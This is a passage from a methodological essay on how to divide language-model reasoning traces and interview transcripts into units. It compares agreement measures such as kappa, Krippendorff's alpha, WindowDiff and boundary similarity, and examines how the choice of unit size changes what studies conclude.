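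A researcher can also ignore the positions that neither coder marked and divide the number of boundaries both coders marked by the number that either marked. This gives 0 for both examples. The measure is easy to explain, but it doesn't correct for chance, so coders who mark boundaries almost everywhere will score well regardless of their criteria.

Kappa also depends on what counts as a possible boundary. If two coders each make ten cuts in a trace of 51 sentences and share five of them, kappa over the 50 gaps between sentences is 0.38. If the trace has 1,001 words and the researcher counts every gap between words, the same cuts give 0.49, because the coders now get credit for not cutting in the middle of sentences. Researchers who report kappa for boundaries therefore need to state which positions they counted, and kappas from studies that counted different positions aren't directly comparable.

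### Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing

Kappa concerns the cuts. Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing concerns the stretches of text between them, and measures how far one coder's units overlap with another's. Like the other coefficients in the alpha family, it compares the disagreement observed, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Perfect agreement makes D_o zero and alpha 1. If the coders do no better than chance, D_o equals D_e and alpha is 0.

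To find D_o, take each place where a unit of A's overlaps with a unit of B's. If the units have lengths a and b, and the text they share has length o, the difference between them is the text that belongs to only one of the two:

d = a + b − 2o

D_o is the average of these differences. In the 20-clause passage, A's and B's units are typically two clauses long and share one clause, so d is usually 2. The units at the two ends differ slightly from this pattern. The differences over all 19 overlaps add up to 37, so D_o is about 1.95.

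For D_e, Krippendorff ignores where the units fell and considers all the ways in which they might have overlapped. Slide a unit of length a past one of length b, a clause at a time, and record the difference at each position. The average is (a² + b²)/(a + b), which is 5.2 for units of four and six clauses. The calculation then pools the positions for every pair of units, whichever coder made them, and leaves out only the pairing of a unit with itself. For units without labels, this reduces to the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths:

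D_e = Σℓ² / Σℓ

A has ten units of two clauses. B has one unit of one clause, eight of two and one of three. The squares of the unit lengths add up to 82 and the lengths to 40, so D_e is 82/40 = 2.05 and alpha is 0.05.

Alpha is thus close to zero where kappa was −0.90. Each of A's units shares about half its text with one of B's, roughly what random placement would produce, and the perfect alternation of the cuts has little effect on overlap. Alpha is more useful for checking whether two judges would be reading much the same text, and kappa for checking whether coders apply the same rule.

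The formula can also account for labels. It multiplies the length of the shared text by a penalty that depends on how far apart the two labels are, then adds the result to the difference. In Krippendorff's numerical example, two observers mark nine units with values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.488 if the values count as separate categories and 0.515 if the calculation ignores them. These results are close, so most of the unreliability must come from finding and placing the units. A much lower alpha with the labels included would have suggested that the observers disagreed mainly about the categories.

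A study should state which version of alpha it used, because Krippendorff has revised the coefficient several times. The formula in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (Krippendorff, 2004) squares the distances between two units' starts and between their ends, so large displacements dominate the result. A pair 5 characters apart at each end contributes 25 + 25 = 50, while a pair 15 apart at one end and 25 at the other contributes 225 + 625 = 850. Krippendorff later published a simplification but withdrew it after researchers in Caen found that it missed some disagreements.

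The 2014 text also contains a related family of coefficients that add up overlapping lengths by category. These would be a poor choice for comparing unlabelled steps. If the steps cover the whole trace without gaps and all belong to one category, moving the boundaries between them doesn't change the coefficients.

### Credit for near misses

Kappa penalises a boundary placed one sentence away from another coder's as heavily as one placed fifty sentences away. *Topical Segmentation of Spoken Narratives* (2022), which divides Holocaust survivors' testimonies by topic, considers exact matching too strict because speakers often move between topics with no clear boundary. Fournier and Inkpen (2012) say in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* that near misses make up a large share of the apparent errors in segmentation and tend to reflect a difficult task more than a poor coder.

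WindowDiff gives partial credit by sliding a window along the text and counting the boundaries inside it. *Text Segmentation based on Semantic Word Embeddings* (2015) sets out the formula for a text of N elements and a window of length k:

WD = (1 / (N − k)) × Σ [b_A(i, i+k) ≠ b_B(i, i+k)]

Here b_A(i, i+k) is the number of boundaries that A placed between positions i and i+k, and the bracket equals 1 when A's count differs from B's. WindowDiff is the share of windows in which the two counts differ, and 0 is the best score. Researchers usually set k to about half the average unit length.

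In the long trace with ten boundaries per coder, that makes the window about 45 sentences long. If the boundaries are well spread out and each of B's falls one sentence after one of A's, WindowDiff is about 0.02, which is close to perfect agreement. If each falls 30 sentences after instead, WindowDiff is about 0.63. Kappa is −0.01 in both cases.

When units are short, the choice of window can determine the result. In the 20-clause passage, a window of half the average unit is one clause long. It gives no credit for near misses, and WindowDiff is 0.95. With a two-clause window, WindowDiff drops to 0.06 because nearly every window contains one cut from each coder. The same problem arises in reasoning traces, where many steps are only a sentence or two long. Boundaries one sentence apart then differ by half a step or more, but a measure designed for topics that last several pages may penalize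 this only slightly.

Window-based measures have other problems. Fournier and Inkpen list several in P_k, an older measure that checks whether two points a fixed distance apart fall in the same unit. For example, P_k penalises a missing boundary more than an extra one. WindowDiff gives too little weight to errors near the beginning and end of a text, because fewer windows cover them, unless the researcher pads both ends.

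Their alternative is an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one segmentation into the other. A change can add a boundary, remove one or move one a short way, so a near miss counts as one move instead of a removal and an addition. However, their 2012 score divides the number of edits by the number of possible boundaries, so ten unrelated cuts per coder in the long trace would again score 98 per cent.

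Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, acknowledges that the earlier measures favour segmentations with few or tightly clustered boundaries. The replacement, boundary similarity, is one minus the total cost of the edits divided by the number of edits plus exact matches, so positions that neither coder marked no longer count. If moving a boundary by one position costs half as much as adding or removing one, the coders of the 20-clause passage, who differ by nine such moves and have no exact matches, score 1 − 4.5/9, or 0.5.

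Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced gamma in 2015. To calculate it, a program first pairs A's units with B's so that the total mismatch in position and label is as small as possible. It may leave a unit unpaired, which adds a fixed amount to the total. It then compares this total with the mismatch between randomly generated segmentations, in the same way as alpha. In *Taming our wild data*, Van Enschot, Spooren and colleagues (2024) point out that coders can disagree about the number, length and alignment of units, and they recommend Mathet's work along with Krippendorff's for assessing this.

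Gamma also produces a list of paired units, so the researcher can see which annotators' units correspond before comparing their labels. But the researcher has to set the penalty for an unpaired unit and the relative weight of position and label, and these settings can change the score.

These measures can rank the same segmentations differently. The table below compares the three ways of dividing the theatre trace from the previous section. The trace's 11 gaps between sentences are the possible boundaries. Alpha treats all sentences as equally long, and boundary similarity again counts moving a boundary by one sentence as half an edit.

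| Rules compared | Guetzkow's index (0 is best) | Kappa | Alpha | Boundary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines and marker words | 0 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Blank lines and quantity sought | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Marker words and quantity sought | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Segmentations by blank lines and by marker words match best on Guetzkow's index and boundary similarity, while those by blank lines and by quantity sought match best on kappa and alpha. Blank lines and marker words share only one boundary, but their other two boundaries are each one sentence apart. Blank lines and quantity sought share two boundaries but differ more widely elsewhere.

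The purpose of the units determines whether a cut that is one sentence off deserves credit. Cutting after sentence 3 instead of sentence 4 makes no difference to someone counting fresh mistakes, but it matters to a judge who sees one unit at a time, because only the later cut keeps sentence 4 with the products it adds. It is therefore sensible to report both a strict measure, such as kappa, and a lenient one, such as boundary similarity. If boundary similarity is high and kappa is low, most of the disagreements are near misses, and the researcher can read them to check whether they are harmless.

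### What human coders achieve

Sociologists disagree about boundaries when they code interviews. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) draws on 101 interviews of about 90 minutes each with staff of think tanks and government research units. The principal investigator and a research assistant first marked any stretch of text to which they thought a code applied. They often chose the same code but marked different amounts of text. One tended to mark a single paragraph, while the other also included the two or three paragraphs before it as background. The researchers could not easily decide whether to count this as agreement.

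To fix this, they had one person set the boundaries. The principal investigator bracketed and coded a transcript, then deleted the codes from a copy and left the brackets. The assistant coded the bracketed passages, so both coders judged the same stretches of text. Agreement improved and, after several rounds of revising the codes, levelled off at 54 per cent for all codes and 65 per cent for the broadest ones. The two coders then discussed their differences, which raised the figures to 96 and 97 per cent. The assistant yielded to the investigator in 69 per cent of the cases they resolved.

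Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may inflate reliability, since a bracket draws the second coder's attention to text they might otherwise have overlooked. They doubt this happened in their own study, where coders mostly disagreed about how much text to mark. To test for inflation, they suggest bracketing the same transcript once narrowly and once with surrounding context, then checking whether coders agree equally well on both versions.

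The risk would be greater in a search for rare events. If an overseer marked only the suspicious remarks in a trace, a second coder would know where to look and would probably confirm most of them. Dividing the whole trace into units removes that hint, although an unusually short unit may still attract attention.

The remedy also leaves the boundaries untested, because all the percentages concern codes on passages that the principal investigator had chosen. Another expert might have chosen different passages. Campbell and colleagues note that two principal investigators could each bracket the same transcript and compare the results. Kappa or alpha could then measure their agreement. Campbell and colleagues rejected alpha for their own codes, partly on the mistaken grounds that it assumes all codes are equally likely. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from how often the coders used each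 code.

*TutorTrace* settled its boundaries by consensus. The first author studied everyone's independent boundaries and proposed a compromise, then announced each proposed boundary aloud while all the annotators watched the recordings again. The annotators accepted every one. This is a reasonable way to produce a single segmentation, but the unanimity is not evidence of reliability, because people who hear a boundary announced are no longer judging independently. The 2.3-second discrepancy from before the discussion is more informative. It would be easier to interpret alongside the typical length of an activity, since two seconds matter far less in a five-minute activity than in a ten-second one.

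No fixed threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable agreement. Campbell and colleagues cite Krippendorff's advice that the standard should depend on the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Agreement on boundaries can be lower in an exploratory study of how models plan than in a test that a developer uses to decide whether to release a model.

### A parser compared with GPT-5 Mini

Studies of reasoning traces usually compare a program's segmentation with a model's. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a parser that cuts at markers such as "Wait", "So" and "Therefore" and merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters with the step after it. The parser produced an average of 62.1 steps per trace on 545 traces that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written for GPQA, a set of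 graduate-level science questions. The researchers compared these steps with a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini.

The parser's steps matched GPT-5 Mini's in 91.5 per cent of cases. Another 8.4 per cent were undersplit, meaning the parser kept together what GPT-5 Mini divided, and fewer than 0.1 per cent were oversplit. One would expect this pattern from a parser that merges short fragments. On average, about five steps in each trace were too large, so the parser's step counts would be consistently a little low by GPT-5 Mini's standard.

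The errors are also unevenly distributed. In 79.3 per cent of traces, at most one step in twenty was wrong, and in 86.7 per cent, at most one in ten. The remaining traces must have much higher error rates to bring the overall rate to 8.5 per cent. If all traces had the same number of steps, the worst 13 per cent would need an average error rate of at least 28 per cent. Long traces may account for part of this, and they are often the ones an overseer most wants to check.

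The 91.5 per cent is a proportion of the parser's steps and is not corrected for chance. Chance agreement is hard to estimate because the paper reports matched steps, not the positions of the cuts. A kappa or an alpha calculated from the same segmentations would correct for chance with little extra work.

More seriously, the two segmentations were not independent. Krippendorff requires reliability data to come from observers who work independently. Banfi and colleagues chose the parser's marker words by inspecting some traces themselves and using a list of keywords that GPT-5 Mini had extracted. They then judged the parser against GPT-5 Mini's segmentation. Some of the agreement therefore arises because the parser splits traces partly where GPT-5 Mini had already indicated that steps begin.

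Even without that overlap, the parser comparison would test accuracy rather than agreement among coders. Campbell and colleagues list accuracy as a third kind of reliability, alongside agreement between coders and one coder's consistency over time. It means agreement with a standard whose own reliability researchers have already established. The parser comparison lacks such a standard, because nobody has shown that GPT-5 Mini would divide these traces the same way twice, or that people would divide them as it does.

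*Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses several models to find defects in a trace, avoids using a model to mark the steps because the segmentation changes from one sample to the next. Banfi and colleagues call the segmentation of traces underdetermined, since neighbouring sentences can be separate steps, connecting remarks or parts of a single calculation. They tried several methods that group sentences by similarity of meaning, but none gave boundaries stable enough for their analysis.

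They did carry out a human check, but on the links between steps. One of the researchers, an outside participant and a Claude model labelled 95 links, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic labels at a kappa of 0.82. All three worked with steps that the parser had already cut, so the check left the boundaries untested, as the brackets did in Campbell and colleagues' interviews.

A direct test would need two or more people to divide a sample of traces without seeing the parser's cuts, GPT-5 Mini's or each other's. The agreement between the people would be the standard for judging the programs. If they reached an alpha of only 0.6 with each other, a parser that reached 0.6 with each of them would be doing about as well as another person, but if they reached 0.9, the same parser would be missing distinctions that people can see. Running GPT-5 Mini several times on the same sample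 would show how much of its disagreement with people comes from variation between its own runs.

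## When the size of the unit changes the conclusion

Disagreement about unit boundaries matters little if every reasonable way of dividing a text leads to the same finding. Chi's guide to verbal analysis describes such a case. Chi and colleagues had students explain a text about the human circulatory system to themselves as they read, then coded the inferences in the students' remarks at two unit sizes. A comment about exercise and blood flow, for example, could count as one large inference or three small ones. Both codings gave the same pattern of results.

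The explanation may be simple arithmetic. If each large inference breaks into about three small ones, a student with 10 large inferences has about 30 small ones and a student with 20 has about 60, so the second student makes twice as many either way. The pattern changes only when some students' large inferences contain more small ones than others' do. If the first student's large inferences each contained four small ones and the second student's only two, both would have 40 small inferences and the difference would disappear.

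Chi and colleagues still preferred the larger unit. Once they split the comment into three, no single unit contained the relation between exercise and blood flow. A student can know about both exercise and blood without seeing that one affects the other, and a coder working with the small units might give that student full credit.

### Relations, long ideas and repetition

To study how statements relate to each other, a researcher needs units large enough to hold more than one statement. In Chi's example about children's knowledge of dinosaurs, one child might say that a dinosaur has sharp teeth and eats meat, and another that it eats meat because it has sharp teeth. Coding by proposition records the same two facts for both children. That is enough to count the facts they have learned, but a researcher who wants to know how well they connect those facts has to keep the sentence whole, since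 the answers differ only in the word "because". An overseer checking whether a model's conclusions follow from its premises likewise needs units that keep the two together.

Unit size also matters when one idea takes several sentences. Suppose an overseer wants to compare how many approaches two models try. One model's trace covers two approaches in ten sentences each, and the other's covers five approaches in four sentences each. Both traces are 20 sentences long, so counting sentences shows no difference, although the second model tried more than twice as many approaches.

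Repetition also distorts counts. Chi points out that counting sentences gives credit to people who are merely talkative, since someone who makes one point three times scores three. Counting distinct ideas avoids this, but the coder then has to decide when two sentences express the same idea.

Repetition also affects rates. If the model in the theatre trace had restated its answer in eight more sentences, its rate of fresh mistakes would have dropped from one in twelve sentences to one in twenty, with no change in the reasoning. Models do repeat themselves, as in the non-productive steps of Pardinas and colleagues' traces. Rewarding models for each step encourages more repetition.

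### The same interviews under nine segmentations

*Exploring the Effects of Segmentation on Semi-Structured Interview Data*, by Zörgő, Swiecki and Ruis, tests how much segmentation matters by analysing the same 26 interviews in nine ways. The interviews averaged about an hour and were with patients in Budapest who used conventional medicine alone or combined it with complementary therapies. The researchers had coded every sentence by hand. The test used six codes for what patients believed had caused their illness, such as stress, food, inherited risk or blocked energy.

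They turned each interview into a connection network, a diagram with a point for each code and a line between any two codes that the patient mentioned close together. The line is thicker for pairs that came up together more often. Six codes can form 15 pairs, so each network can be recorded as 15 numbers, one for the thickness of each possible line. An analyst who sees a thick line between stress and food may conclude that the patient thinks the two act jointly.

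The analyst has to decide what counts as "close together". Zörgő and colleagues kept the codes on the sentences fixed and varied only the stretch of text within which two codes could connect. They treated each interview as a single segment, divided it by topic using a research assistant's boundaries, or divided it by topic using the principal investigator's. In one passage the assistant marked ten segments and the investigator four. For each of these three approaches, they applied three rules within the segments. One recorded only whether a pair of codes occurred in the same segment, another connected each sentence to all the sentences before it, and the last connected each sentence only to the three before it.

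The reference model left the interview whole and connected each sentence to all earlier ones. For each patient, the researchers correlated the reference model's 15 numbers with those from each of the eight alternatives. A correlation of 1 means the lines kept the same relative strengths. On average the correlations were high, and no alternative's average was significantly below 0.90. However, 97 individual comparisons fell below 0.90, some as low as 0.20. With 26 patients and eight alternatives, there were at most 208 comparisons, so at least 46 per cent were below the researchers' threshold for a high correlation.

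The average stayed high partly because it was calculated after Fisher's transformation, a standard adjustment that stretches the scale near 1. If one patient has a correlation of 0.99 and another has 0.20, the ordinary mean is about 0.60, but averaging after the transformation gives 0.89. Patients whose networks hardly changed therefore dominate the average. The test was also lenient, because an alternative passed if the upper end of its confidence interval was above 0.90.

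Two patients show what a low correlation can mean. Patient 16, who had type 1 diabetes, connected psychological, ecological and nutritional causes under every segmentation. Patient 25, who had two inflammatory bowel diseases and used complementary therapies, connected psychological, energy-related, immunological and nutritional causes in the reference model. When each sentence could connect only to the three before it, the network lost the immunological cause and the direct link between energy and nutrition. An analyst using this model would describe a simpler theory of illness from the same words and codes.

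The difference seems to come from how far apart each patient's relevant remarks were. In both interviews, the part between the first and last relevant code made up a little over a fifth of the sentences. But Patient 25's interview was nearly six times as long, and relevant codes in that part appeared once every 41 sentences, compared with once every eight for Patient 16. By these figures, each patient mentioned a cause about a dozen times, but a four-sentence window captures many of the connections in Patient 16's interview and few in Patient 25's.

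None of this makes the reference model more correct than the others. Zörgő and colleagues chose it because people tend to hold one consistent theory of what makes them ill, so remarks far apart in an interview can belong together. They acknowledge that no data set comes with a true segmentation, and that a low correlation may reflect many small changes in line thickness that wouldn't change an analyst's interpretation.

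*Parsing the Continuum*, a later study of how to divide monologues, argues that researchers should fit the segmentation to the research question and develop it together with the codes, whereas Geisler and Swarts recommend dividing the text first. Developing both together may suit the material better, but it also lets a researcher choose, perhaps without noticing, the division that produces the most appealing network.

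### Conclusions about groups and about one person

A group's average can be stable while its members' results change a great deal. Suppose changing the unit moves each person's score up or down at random, typically by 10 points. A report on one person will show that full change, but the average of 500 scores will typically move by 10/√500, or less than half a point, because most of the changes cancel out.

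The changes cancel only if they are unrelated to the groups under comparison. If users of complementary medicine tended to give long, scattered interviews like Patient 25's, a short window would remove more connections from their interviews than from other patients', making their theories of illness appear simpler. Zörgő and colleagues didn't report whether the contrast between their two groups of patients survived each segmentation, so their averages don't rule this out.

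*In Search of Conversational Grain Size* (Siebert-Evenstone, Arastoopour Irgens and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which the size of the unit did change the results. A team of five engineering students designed a robotic exoskeleton over eleven activities, discussing it by text chat. When the researchers allowed codes to connect anywhere within an activity, talk about how to work together appeared closely tied to talk about the design. When they connected each message only to the three before it, that tie weakened, and the links among technical constraints, performance and design reasoning became more prominent.

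A chart of one activity shows where the difference comes from. The students discussed collaboration only at the beginning and the end, and the whole-activity method connected those remarks to everything in between. Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues think this could be reasonable if the opening remarks frame all that follows. When a model states a plan in its first paragraph and never mentions it again, an overseer must likewise decide whether to count the plan as connected to the later steps. That decision depends on how the overseer thinks plans work, and the trace alone may not show whether that view is right.

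*A Method for Determining the Extent of Recent Temporal Context*, by Ruis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues, proposes a way to choose the window length from the data. Zörgő and colleagues summarise the team's 2019 findings from conversations among engineering students. The statistical difference between two groups of students was fairly stable once the window reached four lines, but the features of the networks, and so their interpretation, stabilised only at seven. With a five-line window, a researcher could have reported correctly that the groups differed but described the difference unreliably.

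### Traces rescored under other rules

Researchers have begun to run similar checks on reasoning traces. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, start from the idea that speakers spread information evenly so as not to overload their listeners, and ask whether good model reasoning does the same. They split traces at blank lines and measure the information density of step i as the average entropy H_t over its M_i tokens:

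ID_i = (1 / M_i) × Σ H_t

They rescaled each trace's densities to run from 0 to 1 and calculated two scores. The global score is the variance of the densities, which is high if information is unevenly spread over the trace. The local score counts sudden jumps between neighbouring steps, defined as changes more than three standard deviations from the average change. For each question, they sampled five traces, picked the one with the highest or lowest score, and compared how often these picks were correct. They concluded that good traces are smooth locally and uneven globally.

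They then repeated the analysis with blocks of 2,048 tokens and with cuts at words such as "But" and "Wait". The table shows how often each pattern held across three models and three mathematics competitions. The blank-line results are averages of three runs, and the others come from a single run.

| Segmentation | Locally smooth traces more often correct | Globally uneven traces more often correct |
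|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 (3 reversed) |
| Blocks of 2,048 tokens | 0 of 9 (9 ties) | 8 of 9 (1 reversed) |
| Marker words | 7 of 9 (2 reversed) | 4 of 9 (2 ties, 3 reversed) |

Gwak and colleagues count the nine ties as support, because they define the expected pattern as jumpy traces doing no better than smooth ones. But the ties probably occurred because the local score could not distinguish between the candidates. Among n numbers, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so a jump of more than three standard deviations requires at least eleven changes, and therefore twelve steps. With blocks of 2,048 tokens, the trace must be longer than 22,528 tokens. Any shorter trace scores zero, and when all five candidates score zero, the score cannot be used to choose between them.

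Large blocks also affect the global score. A trace of only two blocks always gets the highest possible variance, 0.25, because rescaling turns its two values into 0 and 1. Picking uneven traces may therefore partly favor short ones. If short attempts are more often right, length could partly explain the eight successes.

With marker words, the local pattern mostly holds, but the global one is close to what chance would produce. When one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was tested on the AIME competition, blank lines gave an accuracy of 52 per cent for globally uneven traces and 33 per cent for even ones. Marker words reversed the order, with 27 per cent for uneven traces and 43 per cent for even ones. Each competition had only 30 questions, so the reversed gap amounts to five questions in one run and could be noise. Gwak and colleagues call the exceptions unsystematic and the trends stable.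 This is fair for the local pattern with marker words, but the evidence for the global pattern is much weaker.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares a process reward model (PRM) that reads a solution from start to finish with one that also reads it backwards. Both are tested on ProcessBench, where the PRM has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The researchers merged some steps, split others and inserted noise. Scores fell by up to 6 points out of 100, but the two-way PRM stayed ahead in all twelve comparisons. The researchers report only the combined effect of these changes, so the result doesn't show whether merging or splitting did more damage.

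Changing the unit can also change a description of how a model reasons. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labels each paragraph of a trace with the mental process it seems to express. In a check on 100 traces, the researchers relabelled the text by sentence, which raised the average number of units per trace from 112 to 182. The mix of processes stayed broadly the same. The largest changes were a 6.15 per cent rise in the category for derivations and a 3.34 per cent fall in the category for organising information.

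Both changes occur because a long derivation in one paragraph counts once by paragraph and many times by sentence, whereas organising information often takes a whole paragraph. Sentences were also easier to classify, since 89 per cent contained a single process, compared with 73 per cent of paragraphs. The researchers kept paragraphs as a compromise to limit the cost of labelling. That seems reasonable for a general profile of a model, but a claim that one model derives 5 per cent more than another would need checking at both sizes.

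### Benchmark averages and single traces

An overseer often has to judge a single trace, perhaps to find out why a model did something alarming. Stable averages are weak evidence about a single trace. Suppose 50 of 100 traces pass under each of two segmentation rules. They could be the same 50 traces, or every trace that passes under one rule could fail under the other. The three studies of rescored traces above report averages but not how many individual verdicts changed. Averages can also hide large differences in segmentation. The parser that Banfi and colleagues tested did well overall but much worse on a minority of traces.

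Some robustness checks hardly test segmentation. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) proposes a warning sign that depends on where steps end. After each step, the model completes the solution five times, and the entropy of the five answers measures how uncertain the model still is. Traces whose entropy never rose from one step to the next were correct more often than the others. To check whether the way of splitting mattered, the study dropped traces with fewer than three steps and repeated the analysis on the remaining 290 of 300. The gap in accuracy stayed at 21.9 percentage points. But removing ten traces could hardly have changed the gap much, and the remaining traces kept their original step boundaries.

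*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated the study with a different rule for splitting traces. The original study split at labels such as "Step 1:", or at line breaks or sentences when it found no labels. Cochran split at blank lines and allowed at most eight units. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, steady traces were right 9.6 percentage points more often than the rest, compared with 11.5 in the original. On the harder MATH-500, the gap was 27.5 points, compared with 33.3. The main finding held despite the new rule and several other changes in procedure.

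The share of steady traces changed more, from 68 per cent in the original to 56 per cent on GSM8K, and from 27 to 15 per cent on MATH-500. Cochran generated new traces, so we can't tell from these figures how many traces would have switched category, but the number of units does affect the test. Suppose entropy has a 10 per cent chance of rising between any two neighbouring units. A trace divided into two units then has a 90 per cent chance of counting as steady. If it is divided into eight, entropy could rise at any of seven points, and the chance of counting as steady drops to 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent.

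Differences of this size occur in practice. Cochran's prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the program split traces at blank lines. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model often followed the instruction literally, so the program treated several steps as one. In a sample of its traces, the median number of units was 2 when split at blank lines and 8 when split at single line breaks. For a Qwen model of similar size, the medians were 7 and 25.

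This also distorted a comparison of averages. The program classed 69 per cent of Mistral's GSM8K traces as steady, compared with 56 per cent of Qwen's, partly because Mistral's had fewer units and so fewer chances to fail. A reader could mistake a formatting habit for steadier reasoning. Within each model, steady traces were still right more often, because the program had treated all of that model's traces the same way. Cochran planned to rerun the analysis with single line breaks but has not done so.

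The blank-line rule also excluded 14 per cent of Mistral's GSM8K traces because they yielded fewer than two usable steps. Cochran examined 100 traces in detail, and the 14 excluded for this reason all had at least two units when split at single line breaks. An overseer with one of those 14 traces would get no verdict using blank lines and could get either verdict using single line breaks, and could not tell from the average gap in accuracy which rule to use.

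## How unit size affects judgements of single steps

A small unit shows where an error is but may be impossible to judge by itself, and enlarging it adds context but puts several moves under one label. In the theatre trace, a judge who sees only sentence 5 cannot check its total of 844 seats. Sentences 1 to 6 together contain everything needed to find the mistake, but if they form one unit, a single mark has to cover a sound set-up, a sensible way to split the multiplication, a wrong product and three sentences that carry it forward.

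### The unit and the context window

An overseer can avoid part of this trade-off by choosing the unit separately from the context window, which is the text the judge may read before marking the unit. A judge who has read sentences 1 to 4 can easily mark sentence 5, so a short unit is a handicap only if the window is equally short. A wider window does not help when a unit combines several reasoning steps. A judge who has read the whole trace still has to give one label to paragraph 1, where two sentences are fine and half of the third is wrong.

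A wide window can also bias the judge. A judge who reads to the end knows that the model caught its mistake, and may score sentence 3 higher than one who stops there. Hiding the later text prevents this bias, and a PRM that scores a trace as the model writes it has no later text to read. But the function of a step sometimes becomes clear only afterwards, as with the check announced in sentence 7.

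### Paragraphs and sentences in the same traces

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, labelled the same traces at two unit sizes. They took their labels from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar mathematics problems, and divided the sessions into episodes. Six of the labels are reading the problem, analysing it, planning, implementing the plan, exploring alternatives and verifying a result. The seventh, monitoring, covers hesitation and remarks about progress.

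The traces came from DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Trained annotators labelled 38 traces, with 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences in total. An average trace had 24 paragraphs of three or four sentences each.

The researchers added paragraph labels because of a problem they call "Plan during Verify". While checking an answer over several paragraphs, a model may plan what to recalculate, do the calculation and hesitate over the result. A coder could label a sentence that announces the next calculation as planning, based on its content, or as verifying, based on its purpose. Coders can record both by first labelling each paragraph as exploring, verifying or general work on the problem, and then giving each sentence one of the seven episode labels.

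Under this scheme, paragraph 3 of the theatre trace counts as verifying, and sentence 9 inside it, which calculates the new total, counts as implementing. Sentence 7 is still hard to label because "Wait" resembles the researchers' example of monitoring ("But wait, hold on"), while "let me check the multiplication" resembles their example of verifying. Separating two moves within one sentence would take a smaller unit, not a second level above the sentence.

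Li, Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could reproduce the human labels. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy with different amounts of help.

| Help given to GPT-4.1 | Paragraphs (3 labels) | Sentences (7 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt only | 0.444 | 0.595 |
| Labelled examples | 0.559 | 0.604 |
| Annotation guidebook | 0.740 | 0.676 |
| Guidebook and examples | 0.757 | 0.681 |

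GPT-4.1 did better on sentences with the basic prompt and better on paragraphs with the guidebook. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o showed the same reversal. The two tasks differ in the number of labels as well as the size of the unit, so these results don't establish that a well-instructed judge finds paragraphs easier. Random guessing would get a third of the paragraphs right but only a seventh of the sentences.

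The kappa formula, with these guessing rates as the chance agreement, gives GPT-4.1 scores of 0.17 on paragraphs and 0.53 on sentences with the basic prompt. With the guidebook and examples, the scores are 0.64 and 0.63, so the advantage of paragraphs almost disappears. This correction assumes that all labels are equally common, but annotators called about a quarter of the sentences analysing and only 6 per cent monitoring. A true kappa would use the actual label frequencies, but the paper reports one only for sentences. Isolating the effect of unit size would require using the same set of labels for both units.

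The table gives clearer evidence that paragraph labels depend more on instructions than sentence labels do. The guidebook and examples together added 31 percentage points for paragraphs and 9 for sentences. Part of the reason is a convention that no reader could guess from the label names. Under the guidebook, only paragraphs in the solver's first attempt normally count as general, even if they include a brief check, and later ones should count as exploring or verifying. Coders following the guidebook also consider the surrounding context, so the label depends heavily on text outside the paragraph, and even a large unit may not contain all the context needed to label it.

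Another result in the paper is a reason to be cautious about small differences. On the 30 per cent of sentences set aside to test smaller models, GPT-4.1 with the guidebook and examples had an accuracy of 0.805, compared with 0.681 on the full set. If the conditions were the same, its accuracy on the other 70 per cent must have been about 0.63. The paper does not explain this gap, which is larger than the difference between paragraphs and sentences in every row of the table except the first.

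GPT-4.1 mislabelled 19.5 per cent of the sentences in that test set. In two-fifths of these errors, it labelled a sentence as verifying when the annotators had labelled it as analysing or implementing. It hardly ever made the opposite mistake. This is what one would expect if the purpose of a passage influenced the label of each sentence in it, but wording that merely sounds like checking could cause the same errors.

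### Keeping the unit small and widening the window

Some of the same researchers later dropped the paragraph labels. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) labelled only sentences, 410,991 of them from 15 models, because a uniform unit makes it easier to count episodes, follow the transitions between them and compare models. They describe this as a choice for scale and simplicity, and do not claim that sentences are the better unit.

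For each label, the judge received the sentence, a guidebook, the earlier text and the labels already assigned to that text, and it had to justify its choice. GPT-5 matched human labels on 86 per cent of 7,067 sentences, with a kappa of 0.83. GPT-4.1 did almost exactly as well, so the improvement over the earlier study did not come from a stronger judge.

The wider window may have helped, but the researchers also changed the problems, revised the guidebook and added an eighth label for stating the final answer. A fair test would vary only how much text the judge sees. Passing on earlier labels can also spread a mistake about the start of a checking passage to the sentences after it.

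In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (September 2026) applied the same seven episodes differently, with an extra category for anything that did not fit, to compare how several recent models organise their reasoning. A program split the traces at blank lines and after full stops, semicolons, question marks and exclamation marks, but kept blocks of code and displayed equations whole. Claude Opus 5 then labelled each unit. It could use the neighbouring units only to resolve references and work out what the target unit was doing, and it could not move the boundaries. The researchers did not tell it which model had written the trace or whether the answer was right, which removes one of the biases that a wide window can introduce.

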